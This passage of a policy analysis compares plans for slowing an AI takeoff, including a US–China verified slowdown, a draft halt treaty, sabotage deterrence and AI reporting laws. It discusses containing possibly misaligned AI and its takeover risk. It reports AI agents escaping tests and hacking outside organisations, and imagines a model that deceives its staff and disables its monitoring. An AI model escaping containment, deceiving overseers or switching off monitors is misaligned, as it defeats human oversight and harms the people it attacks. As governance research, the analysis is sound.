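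Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead is a limited version of the plan, but it doesn't cover having a careless rival close behind, which a Plan C company may well face. The pauses so far have also been short. If AI sped up research fivefold, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would allow about two months' worth of research, and Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run would allow about seven months' worth.

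The plan can also make the race worse. Only the leader can carry it out, so every company that considers itself responsible has a reason to get in front and say it will slow down later. If several companies reason this way, they shorten one another's leads and reach the point where the leader is supposed to slow down sooner, with less time for safety research. The leader may then decide that its lead is too short to give up.

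Greenblatt and Larsen discuss a more drastic option, in which the leader permanently stops developing more capable AI, lets rivals overtake it, and gives them its safety research. This would let the leader put all its resources into safety and show governments how worried it was, but rivals might ignore the research. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would agree to this, though they think it could look obviously right in hindsight.

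They think a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably be the most likely outcome even if a company followed the main plan, and they expect real companies to behave much less sensibly. They still recommend the plan to a company that can't get more time, and want it to keep pushing governments towards Plans A and B.

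## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

A company acting alone can pause only as long as its lead lasts. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement under which the United States and China would slow down together and each could check that the other was doing so. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

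Plan A's authors don't expect governments to follow it. They give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. Even if such a plan is adopted, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse.

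### How the deal would work

In the scenario, the American government realises in the late 2020s that AI is moving too fast. It fears that China would overtake it if it slowed down alone, so it proposes joint regulation. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten that China might well accept, because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

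Neither government trusts the other, so each needs to know that the other has no hidden data centres and that its known ones are used only for permitted work. They would start with new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, almost all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. Inspectors from both sides would make sure that the factories supplied only licensed customers.

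The governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, so they are hard to hide. Many of the others can be found through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The owners would move the chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors could install monitoring equipment and check that nobody had tampered with it. The equipment would take one to two years to prepare. The first batch would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

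Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would still train and sell models, but they would have to publish how they trained them, and no model could exceed an agreed capability ceiling. After an initial halt, the companies would resume building more capable models in January 2030. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate until AI matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and then hold it there.

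During this long pause, researchers use vast numbers of expert-level AI systems to work on alignment. The systems may be misaligned, so the plan relies at first on containing them. Guards search people for storage devices, AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour, and the data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Around 2040, the governments are confident enough in the AI to make the handoff, and superintelligence follows soon after. If alignment were still unsolved around then, they could extend the pause instead of making the handoff.

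### Getting ready before takeoff

In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. That is about 25 months from December 2026, so a two-year effort to build the monitoring equipment would finish just in time if it began immediately. But in their November update, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher, a similar milestone, would likely arrive in 2027. The table shows how late the work could begin and still finish before takeoff ends.

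| Takeoff begins | Length of takeoff | Latest start if the work takes one year | Latest start if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 3 months | December 2026 | December 2025 |
| September 2027 | 18 months | March 2028 | March 2027 |
| End of 2028 | 3 months | March 2028 | March 2027 |
| End of 2028 | 18 months | Mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |

Even these dates are too generous, because equipment that is ready on the last day of takeoff is useless. The politics may take even longer. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) notes that, even in the scenario, governments don't seriously consider such a deal until 2028 or 2029. If engineers wait for a treaty to start, Plan A fails the response test in the fast case and could easily fail it in the middle case.

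Much of the work doesn't need a treaty, though. Kokotajlo wants companies to start building verification devices now, along with tools for auditing a data centre without exposing its owner's secrets. Engineers could also develop kits that restrict an existing data centre to running finished models, so that it could serve customers but not train new models. The AI Futures Project reports in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that parts of this are in progress. A few companies or one government could cover the cost.

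Some of the legal groundwork also exists. In January 2026, the Trump administration introduced rules for selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check who their customers are, who their customers' customers are, and whether the chips are physically secure. Alexander considers this a substantial part of what Plan A requires. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would at least let work start before negotiations finish.

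A fast takeoff would probably leave time only for a crude version of the deal. Alexander expects governments could use simple kill switches until better technology is ready. A complete halt is easier to check than a capability ceiling because inspectors only have to confirm that the machines are off. It would also give engineers time to finish the monitoring equipment. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), thinks the plan would still do a lot of good if governments carried out only part of it or carried it out badly.

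The United States and China would still have to agree to the halt within weeks. They planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that favoured the talks, warned beforehand against expecting a treaty. Some of the people Mowshowitz quotes doubt that any acceptable deal exists, because China would insist on equality and the United States on staying ahead. Mowshowitz replies that many peace agreements looked just as impossible until the two sides signed them.

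### How delay weakens the deal

If the deal holds, it turns a fast takeoff into a slow one, so it then has to pass the duration test. Alexander gives three reasons it can't last indefinitely.

The most obvious risk is that one side may leave. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A takes effect in 2029 and has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57% chance of lasting until 2040 but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years. This is why Plan A recommends using the time quickly rather than pausing for as long as possible.

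Kokotajlo thinks governments have a stronger selfish reason to keep to an AI deal than to a nuclear treaty, because a country's own AI is more likely to turn on it than its own nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to. That reason depends on how strongly the government believes in the danger, and after several quiet years a new president might no longer believe in it.

The deal could also fail because of a covert project. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% range) of the world's AI compute without leaving the United States unambiguous evidence. The untraced 1.5% is therefore close to a worst case, and the group calculates that a project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

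That decade depends on how fast takeoff would otherwise have been. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The world has 200 million, half of them used for AI research, according to a comment by one of the authors on the AI Futures Project's announcement. A company with half of that research compute would have 100 times as much as the covert project. The AI Futures Project estimates that takeoff takes about six times as long with a tenth of the compute, so it would take 36 times as long with a hundredth. The covert project would therefore need 54 years for a takeoff that the company could complete in eighteen months. If the company needed only three months, the covert project would need nine years, and one that began in 2030 would finish before 2040.

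The sixfold figure is uncertain, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. At 3.5, the covert project would take about three years in the fast case and eighteen in the middle case. It could go faster by using the methods that legal companies have to publish. A fast takeoff, when the plan is most needed, is also when it is most vulnerable to cheating, because the covert project has less work to do.

In the scenario, the authors estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of winning and conclude that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might agree to the deal mainly to slow America down, and treat the covert project as an extra chance of winning. The authors hope lie detectors and better auditing will expose any covert project by 2040, but nobody has built a lie detector good enough for this.

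The third problem is that dangerous AI gets easier to build. Alexander reports that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster that costs $1 billion in 2030 would cost $28 million in 2040. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. Once someone can train a dangerous model on the equipment of an ordinary university laboratory, inspectors can no longer find every place where it might happen.

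Phones and laptops aren't a serious problem yet. The largest successful training run spread over many locations was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialized AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could gather in secret. But if training became a hundred times as efficient, 0.05–0.1% would be enough. If production of consumer hardware reaches about twice its current level, the plan allows for limiting that hardware or redesigning its chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, during the long pause.

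### The compute overhang

The plan also risks a much faster takeoff if the deal collapses. Companies keep building data centres while the plan holds back software, and they could then use all that compute. Researchers call such unused potential an overhang.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the later the deal collapsed, the faster takeoff would be, because AI compute would keep growing in the meantime. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times as fast, so a takeoff that began after the deal collapsed would be 25 times as fast in 2033, and about 600 times as fast in 2040, as it would have been before this growth.

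| Length of takeoff without the deal | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If it collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 days | 4 hours |
| 18 months | 3 weeks | 21 hours |
| 10 years | 5 months | 6 days |

The last column is hard to believe, since some experiments have to run one after another. But the direction is clear, and the bottom row is the most worrying because a failed deal could replace a ten-year takeoff with one that nobody has time to manage. Davidson makes a similar point about risk. Making a fast takeoff even faster does little further harm if it was already almost certain to kill everyone, but the overhang could make the world much more dangerous if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a fast takeoff.

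Plan A proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy, so that if the agreement collapsed, everyone would return to roughly where they started. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other country. If either side cheated, the other would cut off the permission and destroy the data centres. Plan A calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

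Davidson doubts it would work. The victim would have to detect the cheating within days or even hours, and the cheat could have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for ways to fool the monitors. The victim would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheat sent troops to defend them or copied the important files elsewhere.

Even with enough time, a government might not respond to cheating by destroying the other side's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side is afraid to strike first. The same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres after the Americans cheated, since China would expect to lose its own in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Each country would still have its pre-deal chips in storage, and the United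 States would go from having almost twice as much compute as China to having ten times as much. China would therefore be giving up its best chance of winning the race that followed.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strike without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. A missile launch is fairly easy to recognise, while experts might disagree for days about whether unusual activity in a data centre broke the rules.

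The plan's data centres in Mongolia don't exist yet, and Kokotajlo's team accepts that they would also need new power stations. Nobody could build all this within three months, or probably within eighteen, which is another problem for the plan if takeoff is fast. An early deal would therefore have to rely on inspectors and kill switches, though the overhang would be small at that stage.

### Restraining research or restraining compute

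Several critics would control chips and worry less about algorithms, while others think the plan does far too little to restrain algorithmic research. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware, which would make controls on big data centres useless. The commenter wants governments to punish people for sharing such discoveries, much as they do for sharing nuclear secrets.

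The authors reply that Plan A does restrain algorithms. Regulators can ban dangerous methods, and companies have less reason to pay for research they must give away to competitors. The authors are open to stricter secrecy if governments want it, but worry that outsiders would find it harder to judge how dangerous AI is. Secrecy would also mean that only the American and Chinese governments knew the most dangerous methods, and each could use them without the other finding out.

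Compulsory publication may not slow research much, since academics publish for free and many researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubts that regulators could manage it, and imagines an American agency with 200 staff that suspects an Indian company of using a new training method. By the time the agency's Indian counterpart replies, European and American companies have copied the method. This commenter thinks such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and is much more confident that governments can control chips and factories.

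Davidson leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories while software improves slowly under supervision. This would prevent the overhang and be easier to reverse, because governments could later allow more construction but would find it very hard to demolish a huge build-out. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce, and one of its members counts such a version among about five plans that can compete with the original.

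Its main reason for preferring more compute is safety. A company with plenty of compute can make a model more capable by making it bigger, and still have it reason in words people can read. With limited compute, it may have to use more efficient designs that reason in strings of numbers nobody can follow. Software improvements can also leak to a covert project, unlike a new data centre.

A fast takeoff would most likely come from better software on existing chips, so a freeze on construction wouldn't stop it. Governments would have to shut down some of those chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would stretch a three-month takeoff to about eighteen months, and an eighteen-month takeoff to nine years. Switching off nine chips out of ten would be enormously expensive, but it wouldn't require anyone to judge which algorithms are dangerous.

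A more extreme proposal is to dismantle the chip industry, which its supporters think would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. The authors call this plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but they worry that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in a world full of data centres, could be decisive in a world without them.

### If the danger is further away

Plan A's drawbacks are easier to justify if superintelligence is near. After 2030, the plan would ban the training of new open-weight models. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, although he thinks rising costs might end such models anyway. He compares the rest of the chip rules to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, which are a nuisance but haven't produced a police state. But the technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, sees a much greater threat to liberty and calls the proposals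 a recipe for authoritarianism.

Alexander concedes that if AI is merely on course to produce some impressive inventions in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". Mowshowitz says carrying out the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. Each government would have given the other the power to harm its economy for no benefit.

A slow takeoff also weakens the case for the deal, although unlike modest progress it still ends in superintelligence. Without an agreement, a ten-year takeoff that began at the end of 2028 would produce superintelligence at the end of 2038, and Plan A would delay that by only a year or two. Inspections and published research might still make the takeoff safer. The extra data centres would be harder to justify, because they would add a risk of sudden takeoff that would not otherwise exist. The authors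 say they would change the recommended pace if their estimates changed.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know which of these worlds we live in, and suggests that supporters and opponents agree in advance on what would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already crossed many supposed red lines. Unemployment could also rise too late to be a useful trigger in a fast takeoff.

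## Stopping development by treaty or by threat of sabotage

Plan A would let AI become as capable as the best human experts and then hold it there. Some researchers want to stop AI earlier, before it can automate AI research, so that takeoff doesn't begin until people are ready. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to do this. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. Under a competing proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any foreign project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, which would require no treaty.

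### The draft treaty

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Training runs of more than 10^24 operations would be banned. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow, according to the conference version of the proposal by Scher and colleagues. People could still use existing models.

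Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At about 10^15 useful operations a second each, they would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Governments would find and monitor chips much as they would under Plan A.

Plan A makes companies publish their training methods, but this treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the inspections. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also make sure permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would be evidence of banned research.

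Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here because the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If the limit on training computation were one hundredth of the amount now needed for a dangerous model, that margin would last about four years at the historical rate. It would last 11 years if the research ban held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, and 48 years if the ban held it to 10% a year. One invention could still use up much of the margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

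Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks to their proposal. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. Scher and colleagues argue that the current path is more likely to lead to tyranny, because ten or fewer people might control superintelligence.

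They don't expect governments to sign such a treaty soon, so they suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The restrictions would last until the danger had passed. One possible condition for lifting them is that alignment researchers have been solving problems successfully for years, which could take decades.

### Building an off switch first

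Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "off switch" now and decide later whether to use it, which is an easier request for governments to accept. The off switch consists of the technical equipment, laws and institutions needed to halt dangerous AI development worldwide.

Barnett and Scher reached this recommendation by comparing four scenarios. In the first, countries build the off switch and eventually use it. In the second, the American government runs a national project to reach superintelligence first and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. In the third, today's light regulation of private companies continues. In the fourth, countries keep one another's AI weak by threatening sabotage. The table gives the risk ratings. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent dictatorship.

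| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher, who made these judgments, favour the halt in the top row. They concede that a halt would be difficult to carry out, and the low ratings in that row assume that it works.

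The off switch could have several levels, and a minimal version might cover only the United States. After an emergency, governments would first deal with the immediate danger, then pause development for months or years while they prepared a longer moratorium. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction might still support building the switch, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism. Having the option to halt development is also attractive when nobody knows how fast takeoff will be.

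In the response test, an off switch shortens the time needed to prepare, but not the time needed to notice a danger and agree to act. Barnett and Scher leave open who would control the switch, what would justify using it, and how many false alarms would be acceptable. OpenAI has taken weeks to decide when to restart paused training, and two rival governments would probably take longer to decide.

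The option could also expire, because shutting down the large data centres would not be enough if dangerous models had already spread widely. Barnett and Scher suggest a fivefold boost to AI research as one possible sign that a model is too dangerous to let spread. If Anthropic's staff are right about their own speed-up, its models have already passed that point. Downloadable models are only months behind the best public ones, so governments may have little time left to build a way to halt development.

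### How much takeoff speed matters to a halt

A plan to halt AI development far below the danger level should depend less on takeoff speed than the other plans do. If a country openly breaks the treaty, the rest of the world has until superintelligence arrives to stop it. If development halted when AI was two years short of takeoff, other countries have those two years plus however long takeoff lasts.

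| Where development halted | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years short of takeoff | 27 months | 42 months | 144 months |
| At the start of takeoff | 3 months | 18 months | 120 months |

With the two-year margin, the others have only about one and a half times as long in the middle case as in the fast case, compared with six times as long without it.

That margin was easier to get in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop development before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which requires more invasive monitoring. Anthropic has since declared that its threshold for automated research has been met, so a treaty would now start close to the bottom row unless countries also gave up their best models. Barnett and Scher consider having countries delete such models, but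 think this would be difficult to verify.

The treaty must also come before takeoff. If takeoff begins in September 2027 and the treaty is phased in over three years from December 2026, superintelligence arrives two years before the treaty takes full effect in the fast case and nine months before in the middle case. In the slow case, takeoff is less than a quarter complete by then, so governments could still stop it partway. Takeoff speed therefore stops mattering only if governments finish the treaty before takeoff starts, which depends mainly on when takeoff starts. An American pause could give governments some more time to negotiate, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

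Once the treaty is in force, the length of the halt depends on how hard alignment is. At the 5% yearly risk of collapse used earlier for Plan A, a treaty has a 21% chance of lasting thirty years. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be about 2.3%. Like Plan A, the treaty would leave a compute overhang if it collapsed, because the coalition would keep existing chips and allow monitored production of new ones. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chip industry but chose the milder version to preserve the safe uses of AI.

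### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival become the only one with superintelligence, since that rival could dominate the others. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Under MAIM, states threaten to wreck a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

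Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope deterrence would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a more stable system with inspections. Their main example of a red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems build the next generation without people.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three parts. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless; if so, a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months; and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that deterrence works as described.

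A rival threatening sabotage first has to know what is happening inside foreign companies. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most AI companies have poor security and that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily. But a spy who can find a data centre may not be able to tell how fast research is going inside it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the plan assumes. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's speed-up even with the company's help, which supports this argument. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might not look for the right signs.

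The rival must then decide whether the project is dangerous enough to attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a country advances in steps too small to justify a response. Anthropic's progress in 2026 fits this pattern. When METR found that the pace had roughly doubled, Anthropic had still not found any work that Claude did fully autonomously, so the red line, read literally, had not been crossed.

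Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be. Small attacks could also show a rival where the line is. This is a good answer to the objection that deterrence needs an exact threshold, but the state making the threat still has to decide when to carry it out.

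Sabotage may only delay a project. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, and Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. A delay may not deter anyone if the potential prize is world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would still help, because a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and would reveal its intentions by doing so.

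### What fast and slow takeoffs do to deterrence

Suppose a rival needs three months to notice the bid, one month to judge it and one more to prepare an effective attack. The rival would be ready two months after superintelligence arrives in the fast case, but more than a year before it arrives in the middle case.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give autonomous research months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. But that range includes three months, which would be too short here. A fast takeoff also leaves no time to escalate gradually. If a state allowed a month each for covert sabotage, cyberattacks and a final warning before missile strikes, the three months would be over before it fired a missile. The state might therefore skip the early steps, which are supposed to give the other side a chance to back down.

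In a slow takeoff, the rival has time to attack but may never see a clear reason to. China might expect to keep up by copying American advances, and Delaney thinks it would then have no need for sabotage. In that case, deterrence would do little to stop both countries from building misaligned superintelligence. Barnett and Scher make a similar point about countries that stop seeking dominance over each other but keep racing for economic reasons.

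A country that is repeatedly sabotaged also learns to defend itself. Over ten years, it could move its data centres underground or spread training over many sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Delaney considers a takeoff of months to years the most workable, because the leader could gain a decisive advantage but its rival would probably have time to respond.

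Deterrence also conflicts with the companies' safety plans. Anthropic and Google want security strong enough to keep out well-funded attackers, but deterrence works only if foreign governments can spy on AI projects and damage them. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to keep out terrorists without keeping out rival states. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might adopt, though weaker security would also make it easier for a rival to steal the models.

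The most serious objection to threatening sabotage is that it could start a war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that any race to superintelligence would create such dangers, even without deterrence, and that agreed warnings and limits would make an attack less likely. They have a point if states would attack anyway, but if states would otherwise hesitate, encouraging them to prepare for sabotage could make war more likely.

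### Treaty and threat compared

In the fast case, the treaty would most likely come too late, though it could still work if it were already in force with a wide margin. Deterrence with a red line at autonomous research would probably fail, because a rival couldn't see what was happening, judge it and act within three months.

If takeoff is slow, governments could still finish the treaty after takeoff begins. They would then have to maintain it for decades and give up the benefits of a takeoff that other safeguards might have made manageable. Deterrence would sacrifice fewer of these benefits, but it could gradually give way to a race in which neither side ever has a good enough reason to attack.

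The two plans could also work together. The treaty allows its members to disrupt a project if diplomacy and sanctions fail, and the five-month response in the example would fit easily into the 27 months that a two-year margin provides in the fast case. MIRI also recommends drawing the red line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which are easier to monitor than research. But a state would then have to threaten attacks over factories and data centres whose danger still seemed remote, and its rivals might not believe the threat.

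## Laws and government control of model releases

Several governments already have rules for the most capable AI models, while treaties and sabotage remain proposals. Most of these rules require developers to report on their models. The reporting laws draw on company frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and add penalties for developers that break the rules. In June 2026, the American government went further and forced a company to withdraw two of its models.

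### Triggers and deadlines

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

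The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks from those models. As adopted in 2024, it gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, once a model meets the criteria for this category. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

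At the federal level in the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to certain models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability.

| Measure | Trigger | Deadlines | Models used only inside a company |
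|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with over 10^25 operations | Two weeks to notify; 2–15 days for serious incidents under the voluntary code | Disputed, because the Act exempts research |
| California SB 53 | Training with over 10^26 operations; most duties also require yearly revenue over $500 million | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are at risk; risk summaries every three months | Framework and confidential summaries must cover them |
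| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours if lives are at risk; risk summaries every three months | Same as California |
| Federal framework | Hacking ability and a planned release | Access for up to 30 days before release | Only if the developer volunteers |
| Export-control order of June 2026 | A letter from the Commerce Department | Immediate | Order barred foreign staff from using them |

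None of these triggers is a rise in the pace of AI research, which is what would mark the start of a takeoff.

### Models that stay inside the company

California's law counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to outsiders, and sharing it mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A company can therefore use a new model for its own research for months before it has to publish a report.

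The law does cover internal use in other ways. A large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around human oversight during that use. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement, according to State Senate records. The developer also sends California a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If the developer hasn't assessed its newest model yet, the summary might not mention that model. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't check them.

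California requires a faster report after an incident, but it defines incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds require physical injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There are no reported injuries from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it could qualify only under the fourth definition, and even that is debatable. A model doubling the pace of AI research would not by itself count as an incident.

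In Europe, it is disputed whether the AI Act covers companies' internal research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Lawyers quickly objected that the Act exempts research and testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission may instead argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The answer matters a great deal because much of a takeoff could happen inside companies before they release anything.

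The federal deadline is counted back from the date a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", and no other release affects it. Developers may ask the government to examine a model during development, but the order doesn't require them to. Keeping a dangerous model from customers, as Anthropic and Google have both done, is usually the cautious choice, but it can also delay the reports and government access that a release would bring.

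### A model's path through the deadlines

Suppose takeoff begins on the day a company finishes training a model and starts using it for AI research. The company sent its last quarterly summary the day before, and it plans to release the model on day 120. On day 60, its staff discover that the model has deceived them and switched off some of its monitoring, which both states treat as an incident. The company obeys every rule, including the voluntary one, but always takes as long as the rules allow.

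| What officials receive | Day | Share of takeoff already over, fast case | Share already over, middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to New York | 63 | 69% | 11% |
| Incident report to California | 75 | 82% | 14% |
| Federal access to the model | 90 | 99% | 16% |
| Quarterly summaries to both states | 91 | 100% | 17% |
| Public report on release | 120 | Takeoff has ended | 22% |

If the model never does anything that counts as an incident, American officials first hear of it on day 90. That is about a day before superintelligence in the fast case and fifteen months before it in the middle case.

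The example assumes the worst timing for the quarterly summaries. If takeoff started at a random point between two summaries, the next would arrive after about six weeks on average, halfway through the fast case. But if the company cancelled the release, two of the five rows would no longer apply, and the federal government might never see the model.

The EU could learn of the model before day 0, because a developer can tell during training that the model will pass 10^25 operations. Officials would know from the developer's notice that a large model was coming, but they couldn't tell from the amount of computation whether it could automate AI research.

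### How long officials have taken to respond

Officials then have to act on the information. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. In the suit, he calls OpenAI a public nuisance and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

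If California took another 118 days to sue after receiving the incident report in the example, it would file on day 193, and a judge would still have to rule. By day 193, superintelligence would have existed for more than three months in the fast case, and about a third of the takeoff would be over in the middle case.

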